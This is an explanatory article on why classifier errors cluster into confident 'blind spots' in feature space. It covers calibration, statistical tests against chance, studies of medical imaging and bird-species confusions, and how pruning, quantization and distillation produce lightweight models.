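# Blind spots in feature space: why model errors cluster and what this means for lightweight models

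## What is a blind spot, and what is a lightweight model?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "safe" or "offensive" for a web page. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and with each answer they output a number that people read as the probability that the answer is right. A wrong answer with a high number is a confident error, and a model has a blind spot when many of its confident errors fall on similar inputs. An overall accuracy figure can hide a blind spot. The usual safeguard is to send uncertain cases to a person, but this doesn't catch errors that the model scores as certain. Lightweight models are small enough to run on phones, cameras and microcontrollers, often without a larger system or a person checking their answers. Whether they have more or worse blind spots than large models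 depends partly on how blind spots are measured.

### From an image to a confidence score

*Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) uses an image network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, which turns any picture into a list of 768 numbers, and trains only one further layer, which takes this list as input. Most classifiers have this structure. Many layers transform the pixels step by step, and the last hidden layer outputs a **feature vector**, here the 768 numbers. With these numbers as coordinates, every image is a point in a 768-dimensional feature space, and images that the network encodes similarly lie close together.

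The final layer is linear. For each class k it holds a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k, and it computes a score from the feature vector h:

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

These scores are the **logits**. They can be any size, so a function called **softmax** converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the dog's photograph gets logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The model outputs "cat", and its **confidence** is the largest probability, about 0.94. A language model works the same way when it picks the next word, with the words in its vocabulary as the classes.

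Softmax assigns probabilities that sum to one across the listed classes, so even a photograph of a bicycle gets probabilities for cat, dog and rabbit. Because the last layer is linear, two images with nearly the same feature vector get nearly the same logits. If the model confidently labels one of them "cat", it does the same for the other, whatever animal it shows.

### Calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard interpretation of a model's confidence: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the probability that a prediction made with confidence p is correct is exactly p. No real model is perfectly calibrated, and a finite test set cannot verify perfect calibration, so we need an approximation.

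The usual one is the **expected calibration error (ECE)**. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here is an invented case with 200 predictions, using bins 0.2 wide (the lowest two are empty):

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
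|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.06. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident. The model is underconfident in the bottom bin, but ECE uses absolute gaps, so the two gaps do not cancel.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this changes the model's confidence but not its accuracy. The logits keep the same order, so the model predicts the same labels as before, including the wrong ones.

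### Confident errors and the people paid to find them

If a model reports a confidence of 0.52 and is wrong, the low score was a warning. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a routine that uses such warnings. A person reviews a photograph only when the model has low confidence about whether it shows a cat, so the review misses errors made with high confidence.

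The distinction goes back to *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), which used Donald Rumsfeld's terms "known unknowns" for low-confidence errors and "unknown unknowns" for confident ones. In their setting, an advertising firm used a model to score web pages so that it could keep its clients' adverts off those with hate speech. Less than 0.1% of pages contained hate speech, which made ordinary checking impractical. If the model was right 95% of the time on each class, an inspector would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the model had passed as harmless, and would also see about 1,000 false alarms.

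So they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit web addresses that the workers thought the model would get wrong. The base payment was one cent, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that rose with the model's confidence in its wrong answer. The task took several redesigns. At first, workers had to wait for a human verdict and could not tell how they were doing. Once the system gave instant feedback, they went after the easy failures, which were harmless pages flagged as hateful. Splitting the task by type of error fixed that problem.

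For hate speech, the model misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of pages from a sample spread evenly over its confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the model had classified the page as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas the errors in the sample were mostly near the decision boundary.

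The pages the workers found seem to have had something in common. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on these finds alone, to tell the missed pages from the false alarms, and it did fairly well on finds held back from training. If the finds had been unrelated, the model would have had nothing to learn. The same model did poorly on the errors from the evenly spread sample, which suggests that the two searches found different kinds of failure. I would not treat this as strong evidence of clustering, though, because a worker who has just earned 50 cents for one page has good reason to look for another like it. Some of the similarity between finds may therefore come from how the workers searched.

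### The white dogs

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an illustration that later papers have reused, in which every dog in the training set is black and every cat is white or brown. Muzzles, whiskers and eyes are also informative, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so a model can classify every training example correctly by relying on colour. A model that does this will consistently label white dogs as cats, with high confidence.

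Lakkaraju and colleagues describe such errors as "clumped together in the feature space". Their feature space consists of describable properties such as colour and nose shape, not a network's internal vectors. The errors could also clump together in those vectors, in two ways. If the network has discarded muzzle shape, white dogs land among white cats, and the region contains both right and wrong answers. If the vectors still record muzzle shape but the last layer gives it almost no weight, white dogs form their own group on the cat side of the boundary, and the network misclassifies nearly all of them.

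A **blind spot** is a region of feature space in which a model is often wrong and usually confident. Counting blind spots requires numerical thresholds for "often" and "usually". For "often", the natural minimum is the error rate implied by the model's confidence. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) observe in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* that 20% of predictions made with 80% confidence should be wrong even in a well-calibrated model. Some errors at that confidence level are therefore expected, but two or three times the expected rate among similar inputs is evidence of a blind spot.

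A well-calibrated model can still have a blind spot. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 photographs, all with confidence 0.9, and gets 900 right, so its ECE is zero. It could still get all 50 photographs of white dogs wrong, with an error rate of about 5% on the other 950. Bennette and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every classifier before searching it for confident errors, so that the errors they found would not just reflect poor calibration.

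### What a blind spot is not

An **adversarial perturbation** is a small, deliberate change to an image, often invisible to people, that makes a model confidently misclassify it. Someone has to construct it, usually by querying the model or using its weights. The white dog is an ordinary, unaltered photograph, but both kinds of error can have the same cause. Some features predict the label well in training but become unreliable when the image changes slightly. Bennette and colleagues reasoned that a confident prediction based on such features would be unusually easy to flip and unusually likely to be wrong. Their search targeted easily flipped images and found errors at a higher rate than expected.

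An **out-of-distribution input** comes from a different source than the training data. The white dogs and the bicycle are examples, since the training set had neither. If the model gives such an input low confidence or the right label, there is no blind spot. Blind spots can also occur on familiar inputs. If a few white dogs were added to the training set, white dogs would no longer be strictly out of distribution, but the model might still misclassify them because colour predicts the right label for nearly everything else.

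Finally, a blind spot differs from a **single hard example**. Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021), a report on a Google contest to collect confident errors, sorts such cases into "rare" and "tricky", and gives a racing car seen at an odd angle through heat shimmer as an example of both. One failure on such a photograph doesn't establish a blind spot. Testing for one requires collecting other images near it in feature space and checking their labels. If the model confidently misclassifies most cars in shimmering air, the original failure came from a blind spot.

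### Four routes to a lightweight model

Edge devices, which run models locally, often have less than 8 GB of memory, according to *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026). The four main ways to fit a model into that memory each change the network differently.

Engineers can make a lightweight model by training a network with few or narrow layers from the start. Its errors come from its own capacity, data and training, because it has no larger parent model. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained image classifiers with between 22,000 and 19.8 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They had in mind uses such as industrial monitoring and medical devices, where the processor may be a microcontroller with at most 256 KB of working memory. Their smallest models were the best calibrated, meaning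 their confidence most closely matched their accuracy, which complicates any count of confident errors.

**Pruning** removes the parts of a trained network that contribute least to its output, and is usually followed by further training to recover accuracy. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, while structured pruning deletes whole filters, channels or layers, leaving a smaller network that ordinary hardware can run faster. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (Fernandez, Valdes and colleagues, 2026) reports that pruning shrank the image network ResNet-152 from 233.2 MB to 98.5 MB and lowered its accuracy by about two points. MobileNet-V2, which was designed to be compact, shrank only from 9.4 MB to 6.8 MB and lost nine points.

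**Quantization** stores a network's weights, and often its intermediate values, at lower precision, typically as 8-bit or 4-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Engineers can round the values in a finished model or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Das, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Large Models for Small Devices* that a model with 7 billion parameters needs 28 GB at 32 bits, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* reports that Apple's 2025 on-device language model stores most of its weights in 2 bits each.

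In **distillation**, a small "student" network trains to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", including the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the classes it does not choose. The student has its own weights and can have a different architecture. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) distils an image model of 6.7 billion parameters into a family of smaller ones, some for laptops. The smallest of its vision transformers has 21.6 million parameters. *Lightweight Distillation of SAM 3 and DINOv3 for Edge-Deployable Individual-Level Livestock Monitoring* (2026) uses it to classify the behaviour of farm animals.

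Engineers often combine these methods. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the example of distilling first and then quantizing, and warns that the order matters. A phone application in the survey by Das and colleagues uses this order to recognise leaf diseases. Its 8-bit student reaches 97.5% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for the four networks that serve as its teacher.

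"Lightweight" therefore covers a very wide range. The 7-billion-parameter language model has some 300,000 times as many parameters as the smallest classifier that Alnemari and colleagues trained, and a finding about one need not hold for the other. How easily a lightweight model can be compared with a large one also depends on how it was made. Rounding the weights usually leaves the feature vector the same length, with coordinates that correspond to the original model's. A student or a separately trained model has its own feature space, sometimes with a different number of dimensions. For example, ConvNeXt-Tiny outputs 768 numbers and ConvNeXt-Base outputs 1,024. One therefore can't use the large model's coordinates to find its blind spot in the small one, and has to run the same images through the small model to see where they land and whether they still fail together.

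## Do confident errors cluster more than chance would produce?

Almost any model, even one with no blind spots, has groups of similar errors, because some of the errors that its confidence predicts will be close together by chance. Suppose a calibrated model labels 4,000 photographs, all with confidence 0.9, and its errors fall at random. If the photographs are divided into 200 regions of 20 neighbours each, a region will contain two errors on average and has only about a 1.1% chance of containing six or more. Across 200 regions, though, about two should contain six or more, and the chance of at least one is roughly 90%. Someone looking for the worst region would therefore probably find an error rate of at least 30%, compared with the expected 10%, even though the model has no blind spots.

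Three times the expected rate is therefore good evidence only if someone picked the region beforehand, for instance because they already doubted the model's performance on white dogs. Chance alone would produce about that rate in the worst of 200 regions.

### Three measures of clustering

Let a region R contain n_R of the n test inputs and E_R of the model's E errors. Three simple measures describe how concentrated the errors are:

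- **Error rate inside the region:** e_R = E_R / n_R
- **Error lift:** L_R = e_R / (E / n)
- **Share of all errors:** S_R = E_R / E

For several bad regions at once, these measures use the regions' combined inputs and errors. For blind spots, the error and input counts include only predictions above a chosen confidence threshold. The share is the lift multiplied by the fraction of inputs in the region: S_R = L_R × n_R / n.

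The measures can rank two models differently. In this invented case, each model labels the same 1,000 inputs, and the worst region is the worst one in that model's own feature space:

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 1,000 inputs | 50 | 150 |
| Inputs in the worst region | 50 | 200 |
| Errors in the worst region | 15 | 80 |
| Error rate inside it | 30% | 40% |
| Error lift | 6.0 | 2.7 |
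| Share of all errors | 30% | 53% |

The small model has a higher error rate in its worst region and a larger share of its errors there, but the large model has more than twice the lift. These results could therefore support or weaken the claim that small models have worse blind spots, depending on the measure used.

Part of the disagreement comes from region size. If we took only 50 inputs from the small model's worst region, with the same 40% error rate, they would contain 20 errors. That is 13% of the small model's errors, compared with 30% for the large model, so the ranking by share reverses. A fair comparison would use the same fraction of inputs for each model, chosen in advance, such as the worst 5%.

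Another problem with lift is that it has a ceiling. No region can have an error rate above 100%, so lift cannot exceed 20 for a model that is wrong 5% of the time, or 6.7 for one that is wrong 15% of the time. Lightweight models are often less accurate than large ones, so their lift may be low only because their average error is higher.

### A fair test against chance

All three measures can also mistake ordinary uncertainty for clustering. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that gives 900 inputs a confidence of 0.95 and another 100, close together near the decision boundary, a confidence of 0.6. It should make about 45 errors on the 900 and 40 on the 100. The small group then holds 47% of all errors at a lift of 4.7, yet the confidence scores already gave full warning of this. Comparing the real errors with errors scattered at random over all 1,000 inputs would show strong clustering.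 A fairer test scatters them only among inputs of equal confidence:

1. Run the model on a labelled test set. For each prediction above the confidence threshold, record the feature vector, the confidence and whether the answer was wrong.
2. Sort the predictions into narrow bins by confidence, such as 0.90 to 0.92.
3. For each error, find the ten nearest neighbours in feature space and work out what share of them are also errors. Average this share over all the errors.
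4. Shuffle the error marks within each bin, leaving the feature vectors where they are, and compute the average again. Do this 1,000 times.

If only ten of the 1,000 shuffles produce an average as high as the real one, chance would give such a result about 1% of the time. The test doesn't require a calibrated model, because shuffling keeps the actual number of errors in each bin. It will therefore correctly find no clustering in the errors of a model that is equally overconfident everywhere.

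Near-duplicates, such as ten frames from one video, can spoil the test because they will fail together and look like a cluster, so the tester should keep only one from each set. The model may also make more errors on one class than on others at the same confidence, which can spoil the test too. If the tester already knows about this difference and wants to find something more specific, they should bin by predicted class as well as by confidence.

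A positive result shows that errors cluster, but it doesn't locate the clusters. Researchers can identify a blind spot by finding candidate regions in one half of the data, fixing their boundaries, and counting the errors in the other half. In that second half, the unlucky regions in the opening example would have about two errors in 20, while a real blind spot would still have most of its excess errors. None of the studies below includes this whole test, but several include parts of it.

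### Errors found and errors expected

Someone checking a model by hand can afford to label only a limited number of inputs, so the practical question is whether those labels turn up more errors than they should. Let p_q be the model's confidence in its answer to query q. If the model is calibrated, that answer is wrong with probability 1 − p_q, and adding these probabilities over the set of queries Q gives the expected number of errors. The **Standardized Discovery Ratio (SDR)** divides the number found by the number expected:

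SDR = (errors found in Q) / Σ_{q in Q} (1 − p_q)

A mean confidence of 0.9 over 50 queries implies 50 × 0.1 = 5 expected errors, so 15 observed errors give a ratio of 3. A ratio slightly above 1 means little with so few queries. If every query has confidence 0.9 and errors are independent, there is almost a one-in-four chance of seven or more errors, which is a ratio of at least 1.4.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, adapted the ratio from medical statistics, where researchers compare the deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risks. They introduced it because they thought earlier searches for confident errors were measuring the wrong thing. Those searches, including the one by Lakkaraju and colleagues, counted any error above a confidence of 0.65 as a discovery. But a calibrated model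 gets 35% of its answers wrong at that level, so a search could succeed by collecting errors that were expected given the model's confidence.

Maurer and Bennette's main example was a 2018 search method by Bansal and Weld, which tried to find errors spread across the whole dataset. Its scoring rule gave credit for every confident prediction near a discovered error, whether or not the error itself was confident. Maurer and Bennette compared the search with a crude method that checks the least confident predictions above the threshold first. The crude method scored higher on all four of Bansal and Weld's datasets under their own scoring rule. This result is damaging because the crude method makes no attempt to find blind spots.

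The SDR can detect a blind spot even when a model is calibrated overall. The calibrated model in the previous section, which misclassified all 50 white dogs with confidence 0.9, has an SDR of 1 over the whole set. Among the white dogs, the model makes 50 errors, compared with the 5 expected from its confidence, so the SDR is 10. *Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term "grouping loss" for the loss caused by such differences between inputs with the same score, and gives examples of accurate, calibrated classifiers in which it is high.

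Bennette and colleagues prove that if the expected ratio for a large random sample is above 1, the model must be overconfident at some level of confidence. The proof doesn't extend to a guided search, because its queries aren't a random sample. A high ratio from a guided search could come from general overconfidence or from a blind spot in a model that is calibrated overall, so it helps to compare it with the ratio from a random search on the same data.

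### Images that flip too easily

Bennette and colleagues designed a search that ranks images by how easily the classifier's answer can be changed. For each image, an algorithm finds a small alteration that makes the classifier switch its answer, and the researchers measure the average change per pixel. They then fit a curve showing the usual size of this change at each confidence level. An image's **adversarial distance** is its own change minus the value on the curve. The search starts with the images that have the lowest distances, where the answer switches much more easily than is usual at that confidence level. The ranking uses no labels, so it can't pick out a group because that group happened to contain errors.

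They tested it on three sets of photographs, each with a different cause of error built in:

- **Cats and dogs:** 25,000 images, with black cats removed from the training half.
- **Faces:** a classifier that learned to tell men from women in colour photographs and then met 10,000 in greyscale.
- **Footwear:** a classifier that learned to tell shoes from other footwear, trained for 75 passes over the data when 25 would have been enough, so that it overfitted.

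The classifiers were small by current standards, with eight convolutional layers and three linear ones. The researchers applied temperature scaling on validation data, then ran each search 1,000 times. For each run, they drew 2,000 test images that the classifier had assigned to one chosen class with confidence above 0.65, and allowed 50 queries.

The result for cats and dogs is the most informative, because that classifier was close to calibrated on the test images. After 20 queries, the adversarial-distance search had found about four times as many errors as expected, while random search and the older methods had found about as many as expected. After 50 queries, the adversarial-distance search had still found more than twice as many as expected. Its first six errors were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which fits a training set in which every cat was light. On the faces, even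 the other searches found nearly twice as many errors as expected. Temperature scaling on colour photographs had not calibrated the classifier for greyscale ones, so much of the excess there was general overconfidence.

These results are good evidence that some confident errors share a detectable weakness. The 1,000 runs are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent tests would be, because they repeatedly sample the same test images and use only one classifier per dataset. The results also don't show that the errors are close together. The adversarial-distance search spread its queries about as widely as random search did, measured by the average distance from an image to the nearest query. But the researchers calculated these distances from compressed pixel values, and images that are far apart in pixels, such as a white poodle on grass and a white terrier on a sofa, can still have almost the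 same feature vector.

Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, extended the method to data other than images. They deliberately biased the training data and used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. The search had a ratio close to 1 on film-review sentences, where the classifier had little or no overconfidence. This is a useful check, because a method that returned high ratios everywhere could not show where a classifier is overconfident. The ratio was about 2 on speech sounds and higher still on yeast proteins. On the proteins, however, every method scored above 1, including random search, so the classifier was overconfident in general.

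### Chest X-rays grouped by their frequencies

A different approach is to group the inputs without looking at the errors, then check whether the model does much worse on some groups. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, did this for DenseNet-121, a standard image network. They trained it separately to detect three conditions: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Each training set had about 39,000 images, all from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The tests also used images from three other collections.

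They grouped the X-rays by frequency spectrum, which describes how much of an image is broad, smooth shading and how much is fine detail. A blurred image has little energy at high frequencies, while a noisy one has a lot. For each image, they averaged the strength of each frequency over all directions and compared the shapes of the resulting curves. They then divided the pooled test images into two to ten clusters.

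They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random diseased X-ray a higher score than a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they made random clusters with the same sizes and the same proportions of diseased images as the spectral clusters. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the AUROC varied more between the spectral clusters than between the random ones for every condition and every number of clusters, in some cases nearly twice as much. Two other network designs, ResNet and EfficientNet, gave similar results.

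The random clusters matched the real ones on size and disease rate, so differences in those can't explain the result. They were not matched on confidence or hospital, and hospital may matter more. Scanners and processing differ between hospitals and could affect the spectrum, and the model's AUROC for atelectasis ranged from 0.739 on one outside collection to 0.888 on another. Some of the variation between clusters may therefore be variation between hospitals, which would still be useful to know but much less surprising than hidden groups of difficult images.

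Halimi and colleagues also clustered the images within each collection by repeatedly merging the most similar ones. The most striking cluster, a group of pleural effusion images from the US National Institutes of Health collection, had an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.835 for the whole collection. Splitting the same images by age, sex or viewing angle gave values between 0.824 and 0.863, so ordinary subgroup checks would not have revealed the problem.

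But this group doesn't seem to be a cluster in the usual sense. Its AUROC exactly matches that of the "outlier" group, which the researchers made by pooling every cluster of fewer than ten images. The images in that group are all unusual, but they need not resemble each other. In two of the nine tests on outside collections, outlier groups did slightly better than average. The evidence that unusual images are risky is fairly good, but the evidence that errors gather among images that look alike is weaker and comes mainly from the comparison with random clusters.

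### The same birds, confused again

A model can also confuse the same labels repeatedly. In *The Value of Being Wrong*, Zhao and Yu (2026) recorded the mistakes of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They asked it to identify photographs of 200 bird species from a list of names, and stored each error as a pair, such as a song sparrow labelled as a fox sparrow.

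Of the 39,800 possible pairs of true species and wrong answer, the 100 most common covered 42.1% of the 4,766 errors in the first set of photographs. To see what chance would give, the researchers re-paired the true species and wrong answers at random, which kept the frequency of each wrong answer but broke its link with particular species. The top 100 pairs then covered only 10.6%. On new photographs, the original 100 pairs covered 45.5% of the errors, so the pattern was not an artefact of choosing those pairs from the first set.

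On new photographs, 94.2% of the mistakes repeated a pair already seen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model misidentified about 80% of the first set, which gave it thousands of opportunities to produce the common confusions, and the figure has no shuffled baseline. The comparison between 42.1% and 10.6% is more reliable.

Exact repetition almost disappeared when there was no fixed list of answers. On questions that require outside knowledge, the top 100 pairs covered 3.4% of errors, compared with 2.3% after shuffling, and only 3.0% of new mistakes repeated an earlier pair. Much of this drop is due to differences in wording, since "round" and "circle" count as different answers. The researchers also compared the answers' meanings, using a separate model that turns text into vectors. Wrong answers had an average similarity of 0.66 to the right ones, compared with 0.52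 for randomly paired answers.

These errors are repeated, but not necessarily confident. Song sparrows and fox sparrows look alike, and a model could regularly confuse them while giving both names a middling probability. Zhao and Yu did not match errors on confidence, so their results can't distinguish blind spots from species that are hard to classify and that the model scores as uncertain. Errors that repeat the same pair of species may also be scattered through feature space rather than concentrated in one region.

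### Wrong answers that resemble each other

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, found that language models' mathematical errors are more tightly grouped than people's. They measured how similar the written errors are to one another, whereas the studies above tested whether a model fails on similar inputs, so the result does not show that models have blind spots.

The researchers collected 224 exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, and had a range of language models write 224 more in the style of a student. Human markers identified the faulty steps, and an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, converted each faulty passage into a vector. The average distance to the nearest neighbours was 0.114 for the language models' errors and 0.176 for the students'. The silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the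 next one, was 0.518 for the language models and 0.334 for the students. The differences were in the same direction when the researchers used a second embedding model and when they left out the answers written by Qwen models.

Machine-written prose is often uniform, and this alone could bring the passages closer together. Measuring the distances between correct passages from the two groups would show how much of the gap comes from style. Fourteen problems are also too few to map where a model fails. The study suggests that a language model's mistakes in mathematics may be less varied than those of a class of students. It doesn't show which problems cause the mistakes, or whether the models were confident.

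### Whose feature space?

A blind spot, as defined here, is a region of the tested model's own feature space, but none of these studies tests for clustering there. Maurer and Bennette used compressed word counts and pixels, and Bennette and colleagues measured spread in compressed pixels. Both groups assumed that the person checking the model might have no access to its internal vectors. Halimi and colleagues computed their spectra from the image, without a network. Zhao and Yu took their vectors for answers from a model other than the one tested, and Mao and colleagues did the same for faulty passages.

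Halimi and colleagues avoided the network's own features because training encourages a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the label, such as scanner noise. If the last hidden layer has discarded the noise, the X-rays that the network gets wrong because of it could be scattered among those it gets right, and a search of that layer would miss them. They tested this only indirectly, by comparing their spectral outliers with the groups flagged by two existing methods for detecting unusual inputs. The AUROC in those groups differed from the overall AUROC by 0.077 and 0.053 on average, compared with 0.103 for the spectral outliers. These averages count improvements as well as drops, and detecting unusual images isn't the same as finding clusters of errors.

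The space used to look for clusters affects which conclusions a result can support. Errors that do not cluster in pixel space may still cluster in the model's own features, because very different photographs can have similar features. Clusters in spectra show that the model fails on groups of similar images, but a monitor that reads only the last hidden layer may be unable to recognise those groups.

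An outside space helps when comparing a lightweight model with a large one, because both models are measured on the same regions with the same number of inputs in each, so differences in region size can't distort the three measures. The shuffling test doesn't need a shared space and can run separately in each model's own feature space. A careful comparison would use both methods, since a small model could have the higher error rate in every shared region and still show less clustering in its own feature space.

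## Why do errors cluster, and why might less capacity make it worse?

A linear last layer gives nearby feature vectors the same confident answer, right or wrong, in models of every size. Size may still affect how many groups of inputs fall on the wrong side of a decision boundary, and whether the model separates those groups from the inputs it classifies correctly.

### How far a confident answer extends

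Suppose a model predicts class a for an input with feature vector h, and compare this with a rival class b. The lead of a over b is the logit gap

m = z_a − z_b = (w_a − w_b) · h + c

where c is the difference between the two classes' constants. If we move from h to a nearby point h + δ, the gap changes by (w_a − w_b) · δ. The size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

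new gap ≥ m − ‖w_a − w_b‖ × ‖δ‖

Class a therefore keeps its lead over b at every point within distance m / ‖w_a − w_b‖ of h.

If a two-class model has a gap of 6 and a weight difference of length 2, class a stays ahead within a distance of 3. Within a distance of 1, the gap is at least 6 − 2 = 4, so the model's confidence in a is at least 1 / (1 + e^−4), or about 0.98. If the true label of every input in that smaller ball is b, the model gets them all wrong with at least that confidence.

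The ball understates the size of the region that gets the same answer, because only movement along w_a − w_b changes the gap. In a 768-dimensional feature space, movement in the 767 directions perpendicular to it leaves the gap unchanged. An input can be very far from h in those directions and still get the same answer with the same confidence. Much of this region may be empty, since real inputs fill only part of feature space.

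With more classes, a has to exceed every other class, and the same gap guarantees less confidence. In a model with 1,000 classes, a gap of 4 over each of the others guarantees a confidence of only about 5%. Guaranteeing 98% requires a gap of about 10.8.

Temperature scaling doesn't shrink the region, since it never changes which class has the highest score. In the two-class example, dividing the logits by 2 only lowers the minimum confidence within a distance of 1, from 0.98 to 0.88.

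The same derivation applies to correct answers, which fill most of a good classifier's confident regions. A blind spot needs a further cause that places many inputs with label b deep inside the region the classifier labels a.

### How inputs end up on the wrong side

The white dogs combine two such causes, missing training data and a misleading cue. If a group is absent from training, its errors add nothing to the training loss, so training does nothing to correct them. The network places the group in feature space using features it learned from other inputs, and inputs that share the misleading cue are likely to end up close together. This is plausible, but Lakkaraju and colleagues assume it for their search method and don't try to prove it. They also assume that the available features can separate such errors from correct predictions, because otherwise finding one error wouldn't help find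 the next.

A single label can also cover several kinds of image that look quite different. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this **hidden stratification**. They took three collections of X-rays, used a radiologist's labels for the subclasses, and measured how well DenseNet image networks did on each. Sensitivity in this table is the share of real cases that the network detects:

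| Subclass | Share of its class | Result on the subclass | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical hip fractures | 13% | Sensitivity 0.911 | 0.981 |
| Subtle hip fractures | 6% | Sensitivity 0.900 | 0.981 |
| Pneumothorax without a chest drain | 20% | AUROC 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Limb abnormality: degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUROC 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Limb abnormality: metal hardware | 11% | AUROC 0.98 | 0.91 |

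The hip network had an excellent overall AUROC of 0.994. It missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and the reported rates imply that about 7 of those 12 were cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of all fractures but nearly 60% of the misses, an error lift of about 4.7. One or two more or fewer misses would change these figures considerably, although the drop in sensitivity for cervical fractures was statistically significant.

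Oakden-Rayner and colleagues conclude that subtle signs, inaccurate labels and misleading cues matter as well as rarity. Some rare abnormalities are easy to detect. Hip fractures below the trochanter, at 5%, are rarer than cervical ones, but the network found 96% of them. Metal hardware is the rarest limb abnormality they measured and the easiest to detect, presumably because it is so visible.

### The missing chest drain

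Pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it by inserting a drain. In a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a drain. A network's AUROC for detecting pneumothorax was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. It was therefore worse at finding untreated patients, who are in the most danger. An overall test score would mostly reflect patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

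The researchers also looked for the problem in the feature vectors that the network computes just before softmax. They ran k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters, on the vectors for the pneumothorax images. They tried two to five clusters and selected a pair of large clusters with very different error rates. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one.

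The studies of clustering in the previous section lacked this kind of evidence. Selecting clusters by their error rates exaggerates the difference in errors, but it can't easily explain the difference in drains, because the selection didn't use the drain labels. Many of the untreated cases that the network missed seem to lie together in its feature space. The same method found almost nothing on the limb X-rays, where hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one. The paper also doesn't report the network's confidence, so the network may have been uncertain about some of the cases it missed.

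### When the labels are wrong

In the limb collection, only 60% of the images that showed degenerative joint disease were labeled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those that showed fractures. Random labeling errors mostly lower a model's confidence rather than cause confident errors. If 40% of a set of similar images are labeled "normal", a model that fits its labels well gives "normal" a probability of 0.4, so it classifies these images as abnormal with a confidence of only 0.6.

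Confident errors require labels that are consistently wrong. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, so labels taken from those reports omit them too. If radiologists almost never recorded mild wear in an old joint, a model would learn to call such joints normal with high confidence. Its answers would then score as correct on a test set labeled from the same reports.

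### Different images, nearly the same features

ConvNeXt-Tiny reduces a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph from 150,528 numbers to 768. A classifier has to discard most differences between images, because it should give the same answer for a cat in sunlight and the same cat in shade. But it can confuse two classes if it discards a difference that separates them. For example, a network that ignores muzzle shape might place white dogs among white cats.

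*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many directions of change could leave a network's score unaffected. If a score depends linearly on d input numbers, one direction of change affects it and the other d − 1 do not. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the network is linear within each of many small patches of input space. Along a straight path through n patches, there are typically d − n directions that have no effect on the score in any of them. For the photograph and a path through 1,000 patches, that is about 149,500 directions.

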